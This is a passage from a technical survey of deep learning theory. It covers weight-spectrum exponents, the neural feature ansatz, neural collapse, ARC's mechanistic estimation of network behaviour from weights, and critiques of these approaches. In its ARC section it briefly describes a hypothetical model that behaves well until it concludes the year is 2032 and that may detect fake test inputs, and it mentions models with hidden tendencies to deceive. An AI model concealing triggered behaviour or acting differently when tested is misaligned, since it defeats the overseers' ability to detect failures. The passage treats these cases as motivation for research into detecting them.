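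*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports exponents between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures. An exponent between 2 and 6 is usually taken to mean that a layer is well trained, a higher one that it is undertrained, and a lower one that it is overfit.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested whether such numbers predict reported test accuracy. Their main measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages over layers. For four series of image networks, they compared it with the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue alone:

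| Series | Models | R², weighted alpha | R², largest eigenvalue alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These values are high, but three of the series have six models or fewer, and in two of those three the exponent added nothing to a plain measure of size. Weighted alpha also ranked two language models in the wrong order. Lower values should indicate better models, but the original GPT, which OpenAI had trained on deficient data, scored 7.01, and the much better GPT2-small scored 9.62. The unweighted average of α ranked them correctly. Martin and colleagues attribute weighted alpha's error to unusually small weights in some of GPT's layers.

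### Why the exponent might be 2

Martin and Hinrichs try to derive the link between eigenvalues and accuracy from statistical mechanics. They approximate a network's accuracy by a product of contributions from its layers. To find a layer's contribution, they treat the trained matrix as a teacher and average over random student matrices. After several approximations, the contribution depends only on the teacher's eigenvalues.

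The theory also gives a condition for an ideal layer. Once the eigenvalues are rescaled to have a mean of 1, the power-law tail should consist of the group of largest eigenvalues whose product is 1, and α should be 2. For example, if the rescaled eigenvalues are 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the tail should be the first three. Martin and Hinrichs report good agreement with this condition in a small three-layer network.

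In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) gives a simpler reason why α = 2 might be special. When the density is λ^(−2), the eigenvalues between 1 and 2 add up to the same total as those between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, because the integral of λ · λ^(−2) over any doubling is ln 2. If α is below 2, a few of the largest eigenvalues dominate the total, which Martin associates with overfitting. He acknowledges that his argument supports, but does not prove, the empirical claim that good layers have α near 2.

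A separate group that includes Mahoney has a Bayesian explanation. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a free energy for the last layer under the assumption that the network fits its training data exactly. With the best choice of scale, it equals a constant plus

½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

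Lower values of the measure should mean better models. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for a large set of image networks, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in a family, chance could produce correlations this strong. The measure showed no correlation with accuracy for vision transformers, or for networks trained with neurons before the last layer randomly switched off. The measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so lower values don't simply indicate heavier tails.

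### Tests and counterexamples

Researchers disagree about whether the tails are power laws at all. Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow found no power-law tail in most of the spectra they examined for *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022). Martin and Hinrichs reply that this result is likely when the exponent and the start of the tail are not fitted jointly. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), another paper from Mahoney's circle, acknowledges that data are often not enough to distinguish a power law from alternatives such as a power law with an exponential cutoff.

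The correlation with accuracy can also change direction. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image networks built for a competition and grouped by depth. Within each group, a lower average α went with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts. But for one of the competition's two tasks, the trend reversed when they pooled the groups. For example, two shallow networks might have exponents of 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 80% and 82%, while two deep ones have exponents of 4.0 and 3.8 and accuracies of 90% and 92%. Within each pair the lower exponent is better, but a line fitted to all four points slopes the other way. The largest eigenvalue had the opposite problem. Bounds from learning theory suggest that smaller is better, but among networks of equal depth, the more accurate ones tended to have larger values.

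The most serious criticism comes from *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026). It first uses the symmetry behind the conservation laws of training. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output of a simple network unchanged, but it multiplies the first layer's largest eigenvalue by 100 and divides the second's by 100. If the two layers have exponents of 2 and 4, their average weighted alpha falls by 2 (using base-10 logarithms), which is most of the gap between GPT and GPT2-small.

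This rescaling doesn't change the exponent α, so they tested α by replacing layers. In 100 networks trained on handwritten digits, they reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. For the third, fourth and fifth of the six layers, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average, but α often moved far outside the range from 2 to 6. When they gave a layer new random weights instead, accuracy dropped to chance, yet some of these layers had an α of about 5. Across replaced layers in GPT-2, GPT2-Large, a ResNet and a vision transformer, the average rank correlation between α and accuracy was between −0.13 and 0.01.

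In a further experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the eigenvalues of every layer and trained only the directions. Networks with exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 all reached around 90% accuracy, so an exponent in the recommended range isn't necessary for learning. But the unrestricted networks reached 96.8%, so the fixed eigenvalues may be worse than the ones training would have found. Experiments with artificial eigenvalues also don't rule out a useful correlation between α and performance among networks trained in the usual way. The evidence supports using α as a rough diagnostic for comparing similar models, but it doesn't show that α causes good performance.

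The exponent describes a layer and its average describes a model, but neither can describe an individual prediction. Swapping the first two columns of a weight matrix leaves all the eigenvalues the same, but the layer then treats its first input as its second. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) makes the related point that networks with heavy-tailed weights can perform badly, because performance depends on whether the strong directions in the weights match those of the function the network has to learn.

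### Training as random motion

Heavy tails might come from the randomness of training rather than from what the network learns. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) studies this possibility for individual weights. As in the earlier stability analysis, a step with learning rate η multiplies a weight's distance from a minimum by 1 − ηk, but the curvature k now varies from batch to batch. Suppose ηk is 3 for a third of batches and 0.5 for the rest. The distance then doubles a third of the time and halves two thirds of the time. If each step also adds a little noise, the distance settles into a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as 1/x^μ. The exponent μ is the positive solution of

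(1/3) · 2^μ + (2/3) · 2^(−μ) = 1

which is μ = 1. Distances a hundred times larger are therefore only about a hundred times rarer, whereas under a bell curve they would practically never occur.

This mechanism makes the individual weights heavy-tailed, and the 2020 paper leaves the eigenvalues to future work. Martin and Hinrichs find that trained networks have heavy tails in the eigenvalues but not in the individual weights, so the mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

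Another approach follows the eigenvalues directly. In 1962 the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how eigenvalues move when a matrix receives small random changes, and found that they repel each other. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has two eigenvalues of 1. Changing both zeros to b moves the eigenvalues to 1 + b and 1 − b, so they separate whether b is positive or negative. Gert Aarts, Biagio Lucini and Chanju Park applied Dyson's equations to training in 2024, with the ratio of learning rate to batch size setting the strength of the noise. Like α, this approach describes a layer's spectrum but not what its directions represent.

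### The neural feature ansatz

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a law that does concern directions in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Write ∇f(x) for the list of numbers that gives how fast the output changes with each input. The average gradient outer product is

G = average over the data of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, each diagonal entry of G is the average squared sensitivity to one input, and the other entries measure how the sensitivities to two inputs vary together. The neural feature ansatz is the hypothesis that, after training,

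W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to Gˢ

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and s is a positive power, often ½. In other words, the first layer responds most strongly to the directions that affect the output most.

Suppose a network with two inputs has learned f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so

| G | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 9 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 |

If the network is linear with one hidden layer, the ansatz follows from the conservation law for linear networks. For training that starts from very small weights, the law says that W₂ᵀW₂ is nearly equal to W₁W₁ᵀ. The gradient is the transpose of W₂W₁, so

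G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G. Here that is G divided by √10, with entries of about 2.85, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.32. The first layer responds nine times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, in terms of squared size.

In nonlinear networks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured correlations above 0.97 between the two sides for various classification tasks. The match was better in networks whose features are thought to change during training, such as those whose weights start near zero. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate for the leading directions, and note that similar rules hold in deeper layers. Some studies report the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which can be high without any learning. In the two-input example, an untrained layer that treats both inputs alike scores 0.71 against G. With 784 inputs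 and a single important direction, the score is only 0.04, so the problem is minor for real images.

### Why the ansatz holds, and where it fails

The chain rule gives G = W₁ᵀKW₁, where K is the same kind of average, but with derivatives taken with respect to the signals entering the hidden neurons. The ansatz therefore depends on K lining up with the weights. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) shows that the weight changes made by gradient descent drive this alignment, and calculates how it develops early in training.

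Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the ansatz for linear networks with L layers, where the power s is 1/L. For less balanced starting weights, they show that the ansatz eventually holds if training uses weight decay. But they construct nonlinear networks that violate the ansatz even while fitting their training data arbitrarily closely.

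*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the ansatz with a law that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. Let h be the input to a layer with weights W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wh. If weight decay adds half of κ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, training stops when

κW = −average of g hᵀ

Multiplying by Wᵀ on the left gives

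κWᵀW = −average of (Wᵀg) hᵀ

where Wᵀg is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Unlike the ansatz, this equation needs no assumption about alignment. It applies to any weight matrix that acts by multiplication, and each training example contributes one term to the average. Its weakness is the need for convergence, which engineers often don't wait for.

Both laws describe directions averaged over data, and these averages can be misleading for a single input. Consider f(x) = x₁x₂, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), and G is the identity matrix, so the two inputs matter equally on average. At the input (3, 0), however, the gradient is (0, 3), so a small change in x₂ alters the output but a change in x₁ has no effect.

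### From a weight pattern to a learning method

Researchers can calculate G for any model with gradients, including kernel methods, whose features normally stay fixed. A recursive feature machine uses G to let a kernel method learn features. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes how the machine fits the data with a kernel, calculates G, uses G to give more weight to the important directions, and repeats these steps. If the target depends only on x₁, the first fit will be more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂, and each round will stretch the x₁ direction further.

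*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied such machines to modular arithmetic, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Neural networks often memorise these sums first and only later, and abruptly, learn the general rule. The machines showed the same kind of late jump, so the jump doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. However, the machines do worse than neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* modifies them to try to close that gap.

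In 2025 Daniel Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin used the method to find concepts inside language models. They collected a model's internal activity on prompts with and without a concept, and trained a recursive feature machine to distinguish the two. The leading eigenvector of G is the direction of activity to which the classifier is most sensitive. Projecting the activity for a new prompt onto this direction helps detect the concept, and adding the direction to the activity steers the model's output towards it. This comes closer to explaining a single prediction than the weight spectrum does, because the projection differs between prompts. But the direction comes from a classifier trained on the model's activity, and it doesn't show how the model computes or uses the concept.

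### Neural collapse

In a classifier's last hidden layer, training can produce a regular arrangement of features called neural collapse. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). The terminal phase begins when the network classifies every training example correctly, though the loss can still fall. During this phase, the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average, as *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) explains. The class averages, measured from their common centre, form a regular simplex, in which all have the same length and every pair makes the same angle. For C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The output weights for each class line up with its average.

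Cross-entropy and weight decay together explain this shape. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and it depends only on how far the correct class's score exceeds the others. Without weight decay, the network could keep lowering the loss by making all its scores larger. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the network has to produce large score differences from weight vectors of limited length.

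For given output weights, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so replacing the features of a class with their average can't raise the average loss. It also shortens them on average, so spread within a class adds length without reducing the loss. Shifting all the class averages by the same amount doesn't help to separate them, so the arrangement that separates them with the least length is centred on zero. If C vectors of length 1 add up to zero, their pairwise inner products must average −1/(C − 1), and convexity favours making all the products equal, which puts the vectors at the corners of a regular simplex.

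In a three-class example, each class has a unit vector that serves as both its feature vector and its output weights, and all scores are doubled. If the vectors are 120° apart, the correct score exceeds each of the others by 3, and the loss is ln(1 + 2e^(−3)) ≈ 0.09. If they are perpendicular, the difference is 2 and the loss is about 0.24.

*Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2020) proves that the simplex is optimal when the features have a fixed length and the space has at least C − 1 dimensions. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) shows that, with weight decay, simplexes are the only global minima, and that at every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss decreases in some direction. Both proofs let the features take any values, whether or not the earlier layers could produce them. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay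 Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) extends the result to actual networks that are wide enough.

Once neural collapse is complete, every training example in a class has practically the same last-layer features and gets practically the same scores, whatever the seed. Neural collapse doesn't guarantee this for new inputs. The model with free features leaves out the inputs, so its best arrangement would be the same if the labels were random. The earlier layers determine whether an ambiguous photograph lands near the cluster for cats or the one for dogs.

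Neural collapse doesn't describe language models well either. The same words can have several correct continuations, so a model can't predict every training token correctly, and the terminal phase never begins. The last layer may also have too few dimensions for a regular simplex with one corner per token. GPT2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but its last layer has only 768 dimensions, which allow at most 769 corners. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* mentions a generalised hypothesis for such cases, in which the class directions spread as evenly as possible over a sphere.

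## Calculating the behaviour of one network from its own weights

Eigenvalues leave out most of what determines a network's outputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead use the complete weights of one particular network to try to deduce how it behaves across a range of inputs, without running it on any of them.

Researchers in this area are mainly interested in rare failures. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Catching this by testing would require a convincing fake document from 2032, and a capable model might spot the fake. Someone who could calculate the model's behaviour from its weights might find the problem without triggering it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simpler example, in which a disaster requires three conditions, each with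 a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. The squared error is typically the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that deduction from the weights can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, a claim called the matching sampling principle.

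More exactly, the principle is that every architecture has a suitable estimation algorithm. For any weights, there must also be an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. Given the weights and π, the algorithm should take at most a constant multiple of the time needed for N runs of the network, and its average squared error should be at most the variance divided by N. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure.

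This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. A short π can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something general about the network. A stricter version of the principle also requires that an algorithm can find π from the steps of the network's training, in about the time training takes.

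ARC explains "mechanistic" by example. Suppose a function takes 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a crude analysis suggests that its average is 0. An algorithm tries 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has checked only those 100 cases and does not assume that the others are similar. ARC believes that if the function always outputs 1, there is a short reason, which π can supply.

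The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offers the principle as a standard for understanding. In *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss. Anyone can then grade an explanation by comparing its accuracy and compute with those of sampling, whereas interpretability researchers often have to judge whether an account seems convincing. However, π may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, which ARC accepts because it wants an algorithm to use the explanation.

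The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and a recent attempt to avoid the problem failed. The squared error of Monte Carlo sampling with N samples is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that some mechanistic method always makes this sum finite, which requires the squared error to fall slightly faster than 1/N. Researchers could then have searched for methods with this property instead of debating what counts as mechanistic. The conjecture held for several kinds of random problem, but in work with ARC an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof language Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in it.

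### From one neuron to a whole layer

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z). If z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The output has a variance of about 0.341, so estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs gives a standard error of √(0.341/10,000), or about 0.006. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001 would take about 34 million inputs.

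Deeper in a network, the inputs to a neuron no longer follow an exact bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, approximately describes their distribution using cumulants, which it calculates layer by layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way dependence. The fourth cumulant of a single variable X with mean 0 is E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])², which is positive if extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. For bell curves, all cumulants beyond the second order are zero.

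Suppose two neurons receive z₁ and z₂, which both follow this bell curve and have a covariance of ρ = 0.6. After the ReLU, each output has mean 0.3989 and variance 0.3408. To find the covariance of the outputs, the method writes the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. Under the bell curve these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so only matching terms contribute:

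Cov = c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2! + c₃²ρ³/3! + c₄²ρ⁴/4! + …

Here cₖ is the average of the product of max(0, z) and the polynomial of degree k. For the ReLU, c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.399, c₃ = 0 and c₄ = −0.399. The terms shown are 0.1500, 0.0286, 0 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.1795. The exact covariance is 0.1796.

Applying the next weight matrix requires no approximation, because the cumulants of a weighted sum can be calculated exactly from those of its parts. If a neuron in the next layer receives the difference s between the two outputs, s has mean 0 and variance 0.3408 + 0.3408 − 2 · 0.1796 = 0.3224. Approximating the distribution of s by a bell curve gives a mean of 0.2265 for max(0, s).

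The true mean is 0.1784. The estimate differs from it because the distribution of s is far from a bell curve. For instance, s is exactly 0 about 35% of the time, when both neurons are off. Including the fourth cumulant of s, which is 0.221, improves the estimate only to 0.2064.

Greater width solves this problem. If the neuron instead sums 100 independent copies of s, each divided by 10, the variance stays the same but the fourth cumulant is 100 times smaller, and the estimate of 0.2265 is off by only about 0.0002. In a wide random network, every neuron sums many weakly dependent terms, so the method can ignore cumulants above some order K.

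Wu and colleagues found that the squared error then falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, but only with two corrections. Without them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. The Hermite series converges quickly for two different neurons, because their covariance is typically about 1/√n. But a neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) doesn't shrink with the width, so cutting the series short would leave an error however wide the network is. The first correction is therefore to expand the square of the ReLU too and calculate the variances directly. The second, used when K is odd, is to track one number from the next order up, such as the sum of all the variances when K is 1.

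### Results for random networks

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinearities, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor of the width, n, when the target squared error is no larger than about 1/n². They tested ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to estimate the true averages. With two hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations for the same accuracy. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware.

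The method does best on rare events. If the last nonlinearity outputs 1 when z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability that z exceeds 3. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many inputs would usually have found no cases, giving an estimate of zero.

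Higher cumulants matter much more for estimates of small probabilities than for means. In the example with 100 copies of s, a bell curve gives a chance of one in 3.5 million that the sum will exceed five standard deviations. Correcting for the fourth cumulant to first order raises this probability by about half, although the same cumulant changed the mean by only 0.1%.

Depth is harder to handle because the approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the squared error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, also governs corrections to infinite-width theory. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026), Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited outsiders to improve on the method. They allowed any approach but strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling.

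The first main phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). L/n was 1/8, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer networks, which makes (L/n)³ 512 times larger. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. One participant, skye_nygaard, scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference by running every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs (*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 2026). These results don't support ARC's expectation, at least for deep networks of modest width. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers chose a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. This brings L/n back to 1/64.

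ARC has also satisfied the principle on problems that don't involve neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates quantities such as the share of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. All these problems have random parameters rather than learned ones.

### Why trained weights are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because high-order cumulants are small there, but training can make a few of them large. Suppose three signals each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the third is always the product of the other two. Each has mean 0 and every pair has covariance 0, as if all three were independent. A calculation that used only means and covariances would therefore predict that a later neuron that fires only when all three are +1 fires an eighth of the time. It actually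 fires a quarter of the time, and the calculation needs the third-order cumulant to get this right.

A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four. Tracking every group at every order is impossible, so the explanation π would have to indicate which ones matter. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build π during training, updating it at each step. One idea is to describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights. The estimator would then treat the weights as typical products of that process.

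In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a reason for watching training instead of analysing only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, no analysis of the weights alone would succeed. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning learned structure into better estimates, and says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

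Existing work on trained networks is limited. *Competing with sampling* describes substantial but unfinished progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

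In the earlier *Low probability estimation*, ARC tried to estimate how often small trained language models, with one to four layers, would rank a particular token first when the true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used a model's internal activity split the activity for each sample into two parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely and corrects for that choice.

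David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that suitable explanations can be found at all. He points out that an explanation has limited room. It would have to include a hidden tendency to deceive but leave out countless other details that, like this tendency, don't affect performance in training. He also notes that some facts, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", have no explanation inside the network.

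An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan has changed. For a network with a trillion weights, π would contain roughly a trillion numbers and help answer any typical question about the network, so nobody would have to choose in advance which behaviours to explain. Facts about the world, such as Obama's name, would count as data, and everything the network computes from them would need an explanation. For example, ARC should be able to deduce how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than it could estimate this by playing out a set of games. The new plan is easier to test than the old one, but much more ambitious.

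### Tiny networks that resist explanation

*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has worked longest on the recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The task is to deduce a network's accuracy on random inputs, drawn from a normal distribution, from its weights.

The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other holds max(0, x₀ − x₁), and the positive one shows which number is smaller. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position.

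The weights of the trained version are slightly less regular. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input plane. In some regions a₀ and a₁ can differ without causing errors, and in the rest they agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁. The wedges make up 1/(2π · 2,048) of the plane, or about one part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Finding this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

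ARC also checks whether such an explanation is complete. Its method, which it calls surprise accounting, adds the number of bits it had to check in the weights to the number that remain unexplained. The total here is about 40 bits, and ARC considers it plausible that training had to fix about that many. A list of every region of a deep network would fail this test because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the list would soon contain more information than the weights.

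| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Full explanation, far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate as good as sampling |

In the network with 432 weights, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked out what five of the 16 neurons approximately compute. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others hold similar maxima that leave out a different number. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining neurons have dense connections that don't fit such a description, and the small errors in the approximations add up. ARC considers the explanation inadequate because nobody can use it to deduce that the accuracy is 95.3%, though many interpretability researchers would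 count explaining the five neurons as a success. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

### Compact proofs

ARC's estimates come without a guarantee, because they rest on assumptions, such as independence, that may be false for a particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, each with a single attention head, trained to output the largest number in a short sequence.

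There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, and no proof needs to be longer than this. With ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ sequences, so a practical proof has to cover many of them at once, which requires using the network's mechanism. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output.

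Suppose the attention score of 50 is at least 5 higher than that of any number up to 48. If 50 is in a given position and the other three numbers are 48 or less, 50 receives at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention. Suppose also that full attention to 50 would put the correct answer 10 points ahead of every other answer, and that full attention to the other numbers could put it at most 20 points behind. The correct answer then leads by at least 0.98 · 10 − 0.02 · 20 = 9.4 points. This one calculation covers 49³ = 117,649 sequences.

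A shorter proof gives a looser bound. If the gap in attention scores is only 0.5, the guaranteed share of attention drops to 35%, and the same calculation can't rule out an error. The proof must then count the whole group as wrong, even if the network answers every sequence in it correctly. Dividing the group into smaller cases would allow the proof to count some of those sequences as correct, but would make it longer. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave tighter bounds.

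Noise in the weights is the main obstacle. Suppose that subtracting the part of a weight matrix that the mechanism explains leaves a sum of 1,000 terms of size 0.01 with irregular signs. If the signs are effectively random, the terms add up to about 0.3. Without checking the signs, a proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all agree and the total is 10. That bound is about 30 times too loose, and the product of two such bounds is about 1,000 times too loose. Checking every sign would fix this but would make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of these structureless errors as a key challenge.

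ARC's approach would treat the signs as independent and use 0.3. This estimate is usually far closer to the truth, but it fails without warning if training has made the signs agree.

Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Yip and colleagues (2024) analysed a network that does modular addition, and treated its hidden neurons as the strips in a numerical integral.

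### From an average to a single input

As the coin-flip network showed, even an exact average is little help in predicting a single output. Similarly, an accuracy of 95% does not identify which inputs are in the other 5%.

A low enough average error rate can show that the network is right in every case. If all 16.8 million sequences are equally likely and the error rate is below one in 16.8 million, the network makes no errors. This rarely helps with text, because the probability of any particular long document is far below the lowest error rate anyone could hope to prove. Compact proofs do better because they work by cases. In the example above, the calculation proves that the output is correct for each of the 117,649 sequences it covers. The output might be right or wrong for a sequence in a group that the proof couldn't certify.

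ARC has also proposed a method for individual inputs, called mechanistic anomaly detection. It would flag inputs on which a model does well for a different reason than usual. But Winer says nobody has managed to turn this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on averages.

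## The case that such theory is too coarse, and the record on large language models

ARC's researchers hope that their work on averages will eventually help with individual inputs, but sceptics doubt that mathematical theory will get that far. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, makes the sceptics' case in *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to Simon and colleagues' proposal for a learning mechanics. He finds the proposal's argument that some theory will exist stronger than its argument that the theory will be broad or useful.

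### What the theory has delivered

Chan complains that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The edge of stability is one such case, since theorists explained the plateau at 2/η after experiments had revealed it. The one clear practical success he names is learning-rate transfer, and he thinks engineers could have found the rules for it by experiment or with a toy model. From talking to engineers, he concludes that academic theory has not helped them with large language models.

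He contrasts this record with research on superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Researchers studied superposition in toy models with much simpler mathematics. Their work led to sparse autoencoders, and at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production.

Simon and colleagues answer the criticism that progress has been slow by arguing that deep learning's successes are recent and have given theorists far more to measure. They add that the field has attracted many more people and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These points explain why a theory might still be missing, but they aren't evidence that one will arrive. To show that theory is useful, they cite training methods it inspired and the way basic knowledge spreads to other fields. For example, doctors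 use X-ray machines because physicists worked out electromagnetism.

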